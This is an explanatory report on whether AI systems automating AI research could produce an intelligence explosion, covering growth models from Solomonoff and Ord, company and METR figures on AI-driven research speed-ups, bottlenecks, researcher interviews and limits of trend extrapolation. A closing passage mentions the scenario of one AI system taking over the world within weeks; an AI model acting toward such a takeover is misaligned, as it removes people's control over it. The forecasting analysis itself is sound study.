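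Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, remarking that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He thought the weak point in his own equations was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past drops in cost had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He guessed that the loop might start about forty years after he wrote and reach the "infinity point" some 11 years later. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" but thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

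In an afterthought he gave a reason why λ might exceed 1 for machines even if it does not for people. Human scientists share ideas mostly through speech and writing, which carry little information, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail. Increasing the machine's capacity might therefore increase its scientific output by a much larger factor. But this argument does not support the value of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' example, because that figure comes from data on human authors of published papers.

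### Between exponential and singular growth

Ord shows that super-exponential growth always leads to infinity in the feedback equation only because the right-hand side is a power of A, and that other equations behave differently. His main example is

dA/dt = A × log A

Here the percentage growth rate is the logarithm of A. It rises slowly as A grows, since multiplying A by ten only adds a fixed amount to it. A therefore grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially, as in the earlier series 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000. This is faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite at every date.

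In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) prefers this form because, he writes, infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with apparently finite matter and energy, and the trends so far fit a double exponential. He attributes the logarithm to a network effect. Ord, who arrived at the equation independently, explains how such an effect could arise. If each of A AI researchers benefits a little from the work of all the others, each one's contribution might rise with the logarithm of A, and their contributions would add up to A × log A.

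However, small changes to the equation can change the result. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm restores the singularity. Growth could also easily drop to exponential or slower if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate one another's work. So as long as improvement is continuous, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity looks like a rare special case.

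### Why singular growth needs ever-shorter rounds

Self-improvement happens in steps, because a developer must design and train a system before it can help to build its successor. Ord compares this to the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. Steps that short make little practical difference, but some rounds of AI improvement could last months or years.

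Growth can differ greatly depending on whether improvement is continuous or comes in rounds. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time measured in years, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If each round of improvement instead takes a year and adds A² at the end, A goes from 1 to 2 in the first year and then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is still far faster than exponential growth, but A can never become infinite, however large the gains per round, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

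Growth can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many rounds of self-improvement fit in before it. That is impossible if the generation time, the time one round takes, is constant or has any minimum above zero. It must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough that the total time stays finite. If round n takes 1/n years, the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and their total grows without limit. If round n takes 1/2^n years, they last ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and infinitely many rounds fit into one year.

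| Rounds completed | Time taken if T = 1/n | Time taken if T = 1/2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 years | 0.500 years |
| 10 | 2.93 years | 0.999 years |
| 100 | 5.19 years | just under 1 year |
| 1,000 | 7.49 years | just under 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 years | just under 1 year |

If the nth round of self-improvement takes T = 1/n years, the total time grows slowly but without limit. One-third plus one-quarter is more than a half, and so is the sum of the next four fractions, the next eight, and so on. Only finitely many rounds can therefore finish before any given date. If T = 1/2^n, each round takes half the time left in the year, so infinitely many rounds fit into one year.

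Ord proves that growth in such a model is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and A grows without bound over the rounds. Whether growth is singular therefore depends mostly on how fast the rounds shorten. If T = 1/n, there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If T = 1/n^1.01, which shrinks only slightly faster, there is a singularity even if round n adds just 1/n to A, though it comes about a hundred years after the start.

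Ord thinks developers are highly unlikely to bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If they can't, strong feedback produces growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time. Such growth is rare in the smooth equations, but Ord considers it the default when improvement comes in rounds.

A falling *doubling* time does not show that growth is singular either. In the example with year-long rounds, A goes through more doublings each year than the year before, so its doubling time falls towards zero even though its generation time never changes. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes 2.6 months, but according to Chan and colleagues, a training run can currently take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for such a run, from about that point either each round would have to more than double A, or the rounds would have to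 get shorter. Chan and colleagues say rounds could be shortened by, for example, repeatedly improving a system after its main training or making training itself more efficient, but they think it is unclear how far these methods can go.

### Why an impossible infinity does not refute the model

Ord argues that a model need only fit over some range, so it can be good even if it eventually predicts infinite research capacity, which nothing a developer builds will have. Exponential growth describes a young colony of bacteria very well, although it would eventually predict more bacteria than the Earth could hold. A hyperbola could likewise fit an intelligence explosion for a short time, while capabilities rose enormously, and then stop fitting. It would be a good model of that period if it fitted better than an exponential curve and explained why progress was accelerating.

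In Chan and colleagues' example, A would become infinite after about 19 months. But the forecast of a tenfold speed-up requires the equation to hold only until A has risen about 360-fold, which happens a month or two earlier. The fact that A cannot be infinite therefore doesn't refute the forecast. A critic would have to show that some limit applies before A has risen that far, or that the equation was wrong from the start.

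Chan and colleagues give some support to both criticisms. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. They also note that researchers have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would be far outside that range and would involve a much larger workforce than any in the data. For example, some problems have to be solved in sequence, so beyond a certain point more researchers would not help. This second point is a better reason for doubt than the infinity, because it applies to the part of the curve that the forecast uses.

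### Phases and ceilings

Ord expects two limits to stop the acceleration at different times. Developers would first reach the shortest generation time they can achieve, and A would later approach a ceiling. If each round improves A by the same percentage, the explosion has four phases:

- **Phase 0:** People do the research, and A grows exponentially.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs and growth is super-exponential.
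- **Phase 2:** The rounds cannot get any shorter, and A again grows exponentially, now at machine speed.
- **Phase 3:** A nears its ceiling, and growth slows until the curve flattens.

Suppose each round improves A by 10%. If a round takes a year, A grows by 10% a year. If developers gradually shorten the rounds to a month and can go no further, growth rises to about 214% a year and stays there. Growth is super-exponential only while the rounds are getting shorter, and even then the growth rate rises more slowly as they approach their minimum length. The outcome also depends on the gain per round. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, A would rise in a straight line once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

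The minimum length of a round of self-improvement depends on what AI is improving. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. A better method for the main stage of training takes months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same, because each improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

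The feedback equation has no ceiling. Even when r is below 1, A keeps rising forever, so a modeller who believes in a limit has to add one. The usual way is to subtract a term that starts small and grows faster than the rest, as in

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

While A is far below K, the subtracted term has little effect and growth is nearly exponential. A grows fastest when it reaches half of K. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. Ord suggests adding a similar term to faster-growing equations. The term could represent a system with little left to improve, or one that has become too large and complicated to improve easily.

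He lists several possible ceilings, at very different heights:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, and could not reliably predict chaotic systems.
- Energy and materials are limited. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
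- The best possible neural network may use computing power much less well than some other design would.
- Training data may lack the information a system needs to learn some skills, such as knowledge that people never put into words.
- Flaws in the AI that starts the process may stop it before any of these limits matter.

If a ceiling stopped an intelligence explosion below the limits of intelligence itself, the resulting systems could have large gaps in their abilities, and explosions that began with different AI systems might end at different levels. People sometimes assume that the result would be omniscient or perfectly rational, but that could be reasonable only if improvement continued to those limits.

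## Evidence on whether AI research is speeding itself up

An intelligence explosion could happen only if AI systems did most of the research that improves AI and their work kept progress accelerating. AI companies publish some figures on both points, but outsiders can check few of them. The main exception is METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic's internal records.

### How much of the research AI does

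*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects most of the figures in this table from company publications, and Chan and colleagues give the earlier figures for code. Each company reported its own figures.

| Company | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of newly merged code that its model Claude wrote | low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in November 2026 |
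| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | about 1% early in 2026, 26% in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of that work in which AI at least "collaborates" | over 90% |
| Anthropic | AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time | about 30,000 in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Days of agent work per day of human work in its research organisation | 5.7 in November 2026 |

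The terms "leads" and "collaborates" belong to a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. When AI collaborates, agents do large chunks of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. When AI leads, people supervise only at a high level. Anthropic says Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any part of the research the company has measured.

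The share of code that AI writes overstates its share of the research, because researchers also choose questions, design experiments and judge results. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that proposed its own ideas, tested them and wrote a paper on the results. Reviewers accepted the paper for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Chan and colleagues also report that in some situations AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, but that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

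The work that people still do limits the overall speed-up. If 90% of a project becomes instantaneous and the remaining 10% takes as long as before, the project is ten times as fast, and further improvements to the automated part make no difference. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for a person to respond. Without the waiting, a session would take about a fifth as long, although the company as a whole would gain less if its staff already run several sessions at once.

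AI already does much of AI research, mostly with people directing it. That is enough for AI to speed up its own development to some extent, but the equations for an intelligence explosion usually assume that AI does all of the research.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

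METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The central estimate is based on an index that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

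METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause of the faster pace, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but called this figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, that share would mean AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

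This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but the estimated size of the effect depends on how one measures it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may be where AI has improved most. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

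Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. That may be a good reason, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgment, and METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

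Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls, where users of its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the company. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait as long for an experiment to finish. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

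Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from automated research rather than more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

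On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. On 9 November, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but the earlier one shows that the announcement was partly a forecast.

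Even a confirmed doubling in the rate of progress would not amount to an intelligence explosion, because the rate could then stay constant at the new level. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for publicly released models could be read in nearly this way, as a single increase in an otherwise constant rate. He argues that this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The case for continuing acceleration therefore depends heavily on a few recent models that the public cannot test.

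A software-driven explosion also requires what the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues call *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems can keep progress accelerating even if the human workforce, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stop growing. Citing the Cunningham team's July 2026 paper, *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, Chan and colleagues report that productivity gains had not reached the level this requires, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. METR's later result does not show that Anthropic has reached it. METR ruled out *faster growth* in computing power as the cause of the speed-up, but Anthropic's computing power was still growing, and nobody knows how fast the company would progress if that growth stopped.

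### Estimates of the returns to research

Fully automated research would accelerate only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The main estimates of r for AI come from a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which uses historical data to compare improvements in AI software with growth in the number of researchers. For example, if training efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

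Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. All are above 1, which suggests acceleration, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade even with full automation.

The ends of these intervals imply very different futures. Suppose β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 1. If r is 0.38, each doubling of software quality takes about 54% longer than the one before. If r is 3.21, each takes a little over a fifth as long as the one before. The 17-month calculation illustrates one possibility and does not reflect this range.

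Chan and colleagues explain several ways the estimates could be wrong. The clearest reason to think r is too high is that computing power grew very quickly over the same period. Some software improvements help mainly in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when a developer trains with a lot of computing power. An estimate that credits researchers with the whole improvement therefore includes some progress that needed bigger computers. In a software-driven explosion, the stock of computers would stay roughly fixed, so r would be lower.

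Other omissions make r look lower than it is. Most estimates cover only the main stage of training, although developers also improve a model afterwards and build better tools around it. These estimates also treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of researchers. But even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, so if AI became more capable and not just cheaper to run, the effective workforce could grow faster than the estimates assume.

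The way researchers are counted could bias the estimate of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted the number of different people who had published papers in a subfield. If that number doubled once while efficiency doubled 1.4 times, they would estimate r at 1.4. But if people in neighbouring fields also contributed, and the true workforce doubled twice, r would be only 0.7. If the true workforce grew more slowly than the number of authors, r would be higher than 1.4.

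Finally, the estimates are based on training efficiency. Reducing the compute needed to run AI systems would enlarge the AI workforce more directly, but nobody knows whether it has similar returns. Together, the estimates make acceleration after full automation somewhat more likely than not, but they are too uncertain to predict how fast it would be.

### What could hold the feedback back

The best reason to expect r to be below 1 is that other fields, including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, have needed many more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate, because earlier researchers had already found the easier ideas. Chan and colleagues reply that an automated workforce could grow far faster than any human one. The price of running a language model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. If better software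 caused all of that fall, a developer could run 100 times as many AI researchers on the same computers in eight months to just over two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

This comparison shows how quickly the workforce could expand, but it cannot replace an estimate of r. Better hardware caused part of the fall in price. More importantly, an AI workforce on fixed computers grows only if researchers keep finding ways to run each AI with less compute, and those ways could become harder to find too.

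An estimate of r also leaves out other obstacles. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, Infobae adds that METR's understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and that METR was not confident in the conclusion. Progress could also continue without accelerating further, for example if a bottleneck held the pace at twice its old level.

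#### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and millions of AI systems doing research might have no more computers than the thousands of people who do the work now. Tom Davidson, who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, told the news site Transformer that limited computing power was "the strongest objection" to one driven by software. In the same article, *When AI starts writing itself*, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, argues that automating research effort would be useful but would not bring enormous progress by itself.

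Whether a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. In a 2025 paper, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and C. Wu analysed what would happen if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion would then be impossible. More efficient algorithms would not remove the obstacle, because while they reduce the compute each experiment needs, they also let the developer train a more advanced model, and testing ideas for that model requires proportionally larger experiments. The number of useful experiments therefore stays about the same, however many AI researchers are available to run them.

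If small experiments remain informative, this obstacle is much weaker. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to larger ones, and AI might find better ways to do so. But some ideas may work in a small model and fail in a large one. Chan and colleagues think the available data are not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

Pistillo and colleagues cite a thought experiment from an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown. If the most brilliant people in the world all worked at one AI company but had a hundredth of the computing power, there would probably be less progress than there is today. This is a good reason to think that talent cannot easily replace computers. But in a software-driven explosion the company would keep all its computers and gain researchers, so the example does not show how much the extra researchers would add.

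#### Data

AI systems have learned largely from text on the internet and from examples of expert work. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for systems that outperform them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around this. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and the model learns from those that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well because an agent can change some code, run it and measure the result. In biology, an agent may have to wait for a slow and expensive experiment.

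Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who is sceptical of an explosion, expects the need for real-world data to severely limit progress. As Transformer summarises his argument, a model could reason perfectly and still make no progress if it lacked crucial facts about how the world works. Erdil agrees that much of the world's detail has to be observed. Davidson replies that AI research is a special case, because the companies that build the models also produce the data on how people do that research.

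Davidson's reply is convincing for the parts of AI research that give quick and clear feedback, but it does not apply to science in general. An explosion could therefore produce systems that are extremely good at AI research and programming without an equal advance in medicine or politics. METR's result is limited in the same way, because its index covers the kind of task for which data are easiest to generate.

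#### Tasks that resist automation

A few tasks that only people can do might hold up everything else. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarise an economic model of this problem. The model includes software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more computers. They ask what share of tasks AI must take over before growth becomes *explosive*, which in their model means singular growth.

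One estimate is that AI would have to automate 13% of tasks to cause explosive growth, if it automates the same share in every sector. Hardware research matters especially because new ideas there have historically become harder to find much more slowly than in other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

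The low figure depends on the model's assumption that doing much more of one task can make up for doing no more of another. If AI takes over 13% of equally important tasks and does a hundred times as much of them, while people do no more of the rest, total output rises by about 82%. If every product needed all the tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine, output would not rise at all.

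Davidson and colleagues think real bottlenecks of this kind are important. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have argued that these bottlenecks would make growth from AI trail off, because each additional AI worker would help less. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth could still become explosive if AI took over new tasks fast enough. This follows from their model, but as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

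Anthropic's figure of 26% covers work inside one AI company, while the model's 13% threshold applies to automation throughout the economy, so the figure does not show that the threshold has been crossed. Crossing it would not bring rapid change straight away. If the feedback were only just strong enough, output might take many decades to become infinite in the model's equation. One illustrative calculation, which assumes full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere, gives six years, but it ignores bottlenecks.

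These results also don't independently support Chan and colleagues' argument, because Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers. Korinek now works for Anthropic, although he did the research on the economic model at the University of Virginia.

#### Long training runs

The last obstacle, on which direct evidence is scarcest, is that training runs of three months or more might set a minimum length for each round of improvement. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026, so a new model was finishing every month or two.

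The time between one model's completion and the next is not necessarily the generation time, because a company can train several models at once. A model that finished in September may have benefited little from one that finished in July. To measure the generation time, an outsider would need to know when each model began to help with research and which later model benefited from that work. Companies could publish this information.

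### What AI researchers expect

Because the data are so limited, the views of AI researchers are worth considering, although they are a weaker guide than measurements. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities, other businesses and non-profits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

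The participants disagreed much more about possible obstacles. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from better coding assistants to systems that could do research, while academics more often thought that AI would need a conceptual breakthrough. Participants expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds in 16 interviews. They named computing power as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in five.

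Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Some thought AI lacked creativity. Two thought the difficulty was judging ideas, since a system can easily generate thousands of them. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. If this is right, a large automated workforce could use much of its computing power to test ideas that an excellent researcher would have rejected.

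Company and university researchers both have reasons to be biased. Several participants said that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the leading companies, and sceptics added that those companies have a financial interest in exaggerating what their systems can do. One participant said that anyone who raises the subject in a university risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But company researchers have the advantage of seeing new systems before anyone else. One said that colleagues had watched confident predictions of failure turn out to be wrong.

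The interviews cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed to take part. They sought people who had published on self-improvement, attended relevant workshops or been recommended by other participants, so the sample probably contains many people with an unusual interest in the subject. A single author devised the categories for analysing the answers, and Claude helped sort participants into some of them.

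The participants heard an intelligence explosion defined as a process in which each AI develops a better one faster than the last, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". But growth that speeds up in this way would normally be faster than exponential, while steady exponential growth would fit the old trend, so a participant who found the scenario plausible may have had either in mind. The interviews also took place just before the year in which METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, so some sceptics and some believers may since have changed their minds.

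## Why trends stop predicting when their causes change

Anyone who extends a curve assumes that whatever produced the data will keep working the same way. The dates on a chart of AI progress stand in for the actual causes, which have changed over time, such as the number of researchers, the money companies spend and the computers they can buy. Extending the curve is convenient because the forecaster needn't know how these causes combine, but it works only while they keep changing in the same way.

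Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, lists a dozen observations about growth that might bear on machine intelligence. For example, a chess program's rating rises linearly as its computing power grows exponentially, and the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years. He finds no single law behind these observations, but most of the processes behave fairly regularly, and he infers that the shape of each curve depends on how the underlying process works. A forecaster can therefore rely on the shape while the process works the same way, but has no particular reason to rely on it once that changes.

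### Structural breaks and the Lucas critique

A *structural break* is a change in the process that produces a series of data, after which relations estimated on the earlier data no longer hold. Yudkowsky describes what amounts to a physical example, the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started in Chicago in December 1942. A rod that absorbed neutrons held the reaction back. Each time the team pulled the rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, and an observer who had seen only the chart would have expected the same from the next pull. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and announced that this time the trace would "climb and continue to climb". The count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before the team shut the reactor down.

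Fermi knew that the outcome depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced on average. While that average was below 1, the neutron count leveled off after every pull of the control rod. The last pull raised the average to 1.0006, and that small change in the cause was enough to end the pattern. Fermi also predicted the break, so the failure of a trend does not by itself mean that the future is unpredictable. But Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands machine intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium, and he does not argue that an intelligence explosion would resemble a reactor.

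Economists call a related problem the *Lucas critique*. By the 1970s, economic forecasting models included the Phillips curve, a relation in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. The models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that these models could forecast well in the short term and still provide no useful information about the results of such a policy.

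Suppose workers expect prices to rise by 2% a year and agree their wages on that basis. If prices rise by 5% instead, labour becomes cheaper for employers in real terms, so they hire more people. If the government then holds inflation at 5%, workers come to expect it and ask for matching raises, so the extra hiring stops. The old relation between inflation and hiring depended on what workers expected, and the policy changed their expectations. According to Yudkowsky, this happened when the US Federal Reserve stopped trying to moderate inflation. Some Keynesian economists explain the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s differently, but Lucas's reasoning doesn't depend on that episode.

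Lucas also explained why forecasters might not notice the problem. They re-estimated their equations often, made little use of data from before 1947, and adjusted their next forecast when recent ones had all missed in the same direction. These habits kept short-term forecasts accurate while the underlying relation drifted. He warned that over longer periods, ignoring the systematic causes of the drift would lead to "large, unpredictable errors". A run of accurate short-term forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a long-term forecast from the same model will be accurate.

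Lucas was mainly concerned with people who change their behavior because their expectations change. Applying his argument to AI extends it, because the AI trend could break without anyone's expectations changing. In a note, he mentioned that technological change could also shift economic relationships, but he thought random drift described such change well, whereas an intelligence explosion would push in one direction.

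While people did AI research, their number and speed changed slowly and depended little on how good the latest AI system was. If AI systems do the research, the supply of labour depends mainly on how good those systems are, which is what the forecaster wants to predict.

In the feedback equation, research labour, E, at first grows for reasons outside the equation and later becomes proportional to software quality, A. The equation can stay the same while the curve it produces changes from a steady exponential into something else. Because AI already does part of the work, the switch would be gradual, and there may be no date when a forecaster could say the old process had ended.

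### A steady trend and an accelerating path

The 17-month calculation gives an idea of how such a failure would unfold. Suppose a forecaster has correctly found that software quality doubles every 4.5 months. AI then takes over all the research, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software quality starts at 1.

| Month | Old trend | Accelerating path | How many times too low the old trend is | Month in which the old trend reaches the accelerating path's value |
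|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 7.9 | 3.4 | 4 | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| 10.5 | 5.0 | 8 | 1.6 | 13.5 |
| 14.0 | 8.6 | 32 | 3.7 | 22.5 |
| 16.0 | 11.8 | 128 | 11 | 31.5 |
| 17.2 | 14.1 | 512 | 36 | 40.5 |

The old trend looks usable for most of a year. After almost eight months it is about 15% too low, which could easily be measurement error. After 14 months it is too low by a factor of nearly four, and that factor then grows about tenfold in a little over three months. The dates it predicts are one month late at first and almost two years late by the end.

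A speed-up would be visible earlier in the pace of progress than in the level, because the pace is already 1.7 times its old value after eight months. But if the uncertainty were as wide as in METR's estimates for Anthropic, it would be hard to distinguish a 1.7-fold speed-up from no speed-up.

Correcting the forecast along the way still leaves it far too low. Suppose that after 10.5 months the forecaster sees that quality has reached 8 instead of 5. If she starts again from 8 and keeps the old doubling time, much as Lucas's forecasters adjusted their equations, she will predict about 22 for month 17.2, when the true figure is 512. If she also adopts the latest doubling time of 2.6 months, she will still predict only about 48.

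This assumes that r is above 1, but the estimates also allow for lower values, in which case the old trend could overestimate progress. With r at 0.5 and the same first doubling, software quality would be about 7 after 17 months, half of what the trend implied. Automating research can therefore make a forecast wrong even without an explosion, unless r is close to 1, though the error is much smaller when r is below 1.

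### What a finite record leaves open

A forecaster who has noticed that the doublings are getting shorter might hope that a few more months of data will show whether growth is running away. But Ord's measure that grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months, which stays finite if the pattern continues, could also follow a hyperbola from the end of the third month and reach infinity three and a half months later:

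| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth if the pattern continues | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Growth on the hyperbola | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 67% | 200% | infinite |

After four months, the two histories have identical monthly figures, so a forecaster cannot choose between them from those figures alone. More data would settle this case, but someone could construct another pair of curves that agreed over the longer record and diverged afterwards.

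Ord's general argument adds up the time a process spends at each level of capability, from the present level to infinity. The faster capability rises, the less time the process spends at each level. Growth is singular, meaning that capability reaches infinity in a finite time, if and only if the total is finite. Past data cover only the levels the process has already passed, but the total depends on the levels above, so slow growth now can give way to extreme growth later, or the reverse.

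Ord thinks a finite record still has some value. If a 1% rise in capability raises the speed of progress by more than 1%, that is limited evidence for an explosion. He also suggests looking at how this effect is changing, and at how quickly and how far developers can shorten a round of improvement. But very small differences near the borderline lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are rough.

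His result is strictly about infinity, which most forecasters don't worry about, but the same difficulty affects the more practical question of how long an acceleration will last. Three successive doublings that take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months are consistent with doubling times that keep shortening for years and with ones that are about to settle at 2.6 months, so a forecaster needs information beyond the curve to choose between them.

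### Hanson and Yudkowsky on past cases and causal models

Forecasters could rely on the record of similar cases or on a model of the causes. In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote a series of blog posts debating which to trust, and they later collected the posts in a book.

*Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) applied a distinction from psychology to forecasts of a singularity. People estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they ask when they finished last year than if they picture the shops and the list. Psychologists call the comparison with similar cases the *outside view* and the estimate from details the *inside view*. Hanson complained that nearly everyone who wrote about a singularity took the inside view and forgot how quickly errors build up in a detailed argument. He proposed comparing a singularity with about four earlier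 transitions to faster growth: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He warned that people would offer reasons why the next case was an exception, as they had during the dotcom boom, and recommended "a wary open mind".

Hanson's comparison cases are all breaks in a trend, and he concluded that another was perhaps overdue and would bring far faster growth. But he doubted the kind of break that many writers on AI had in mind, in which one system in a basement takes over the world within weeks. His position complicates the claim that past trends could become an unreliable guide, because a long enough record may contain breaks as well as smooth stretches, and a forecaster can use the breaks.

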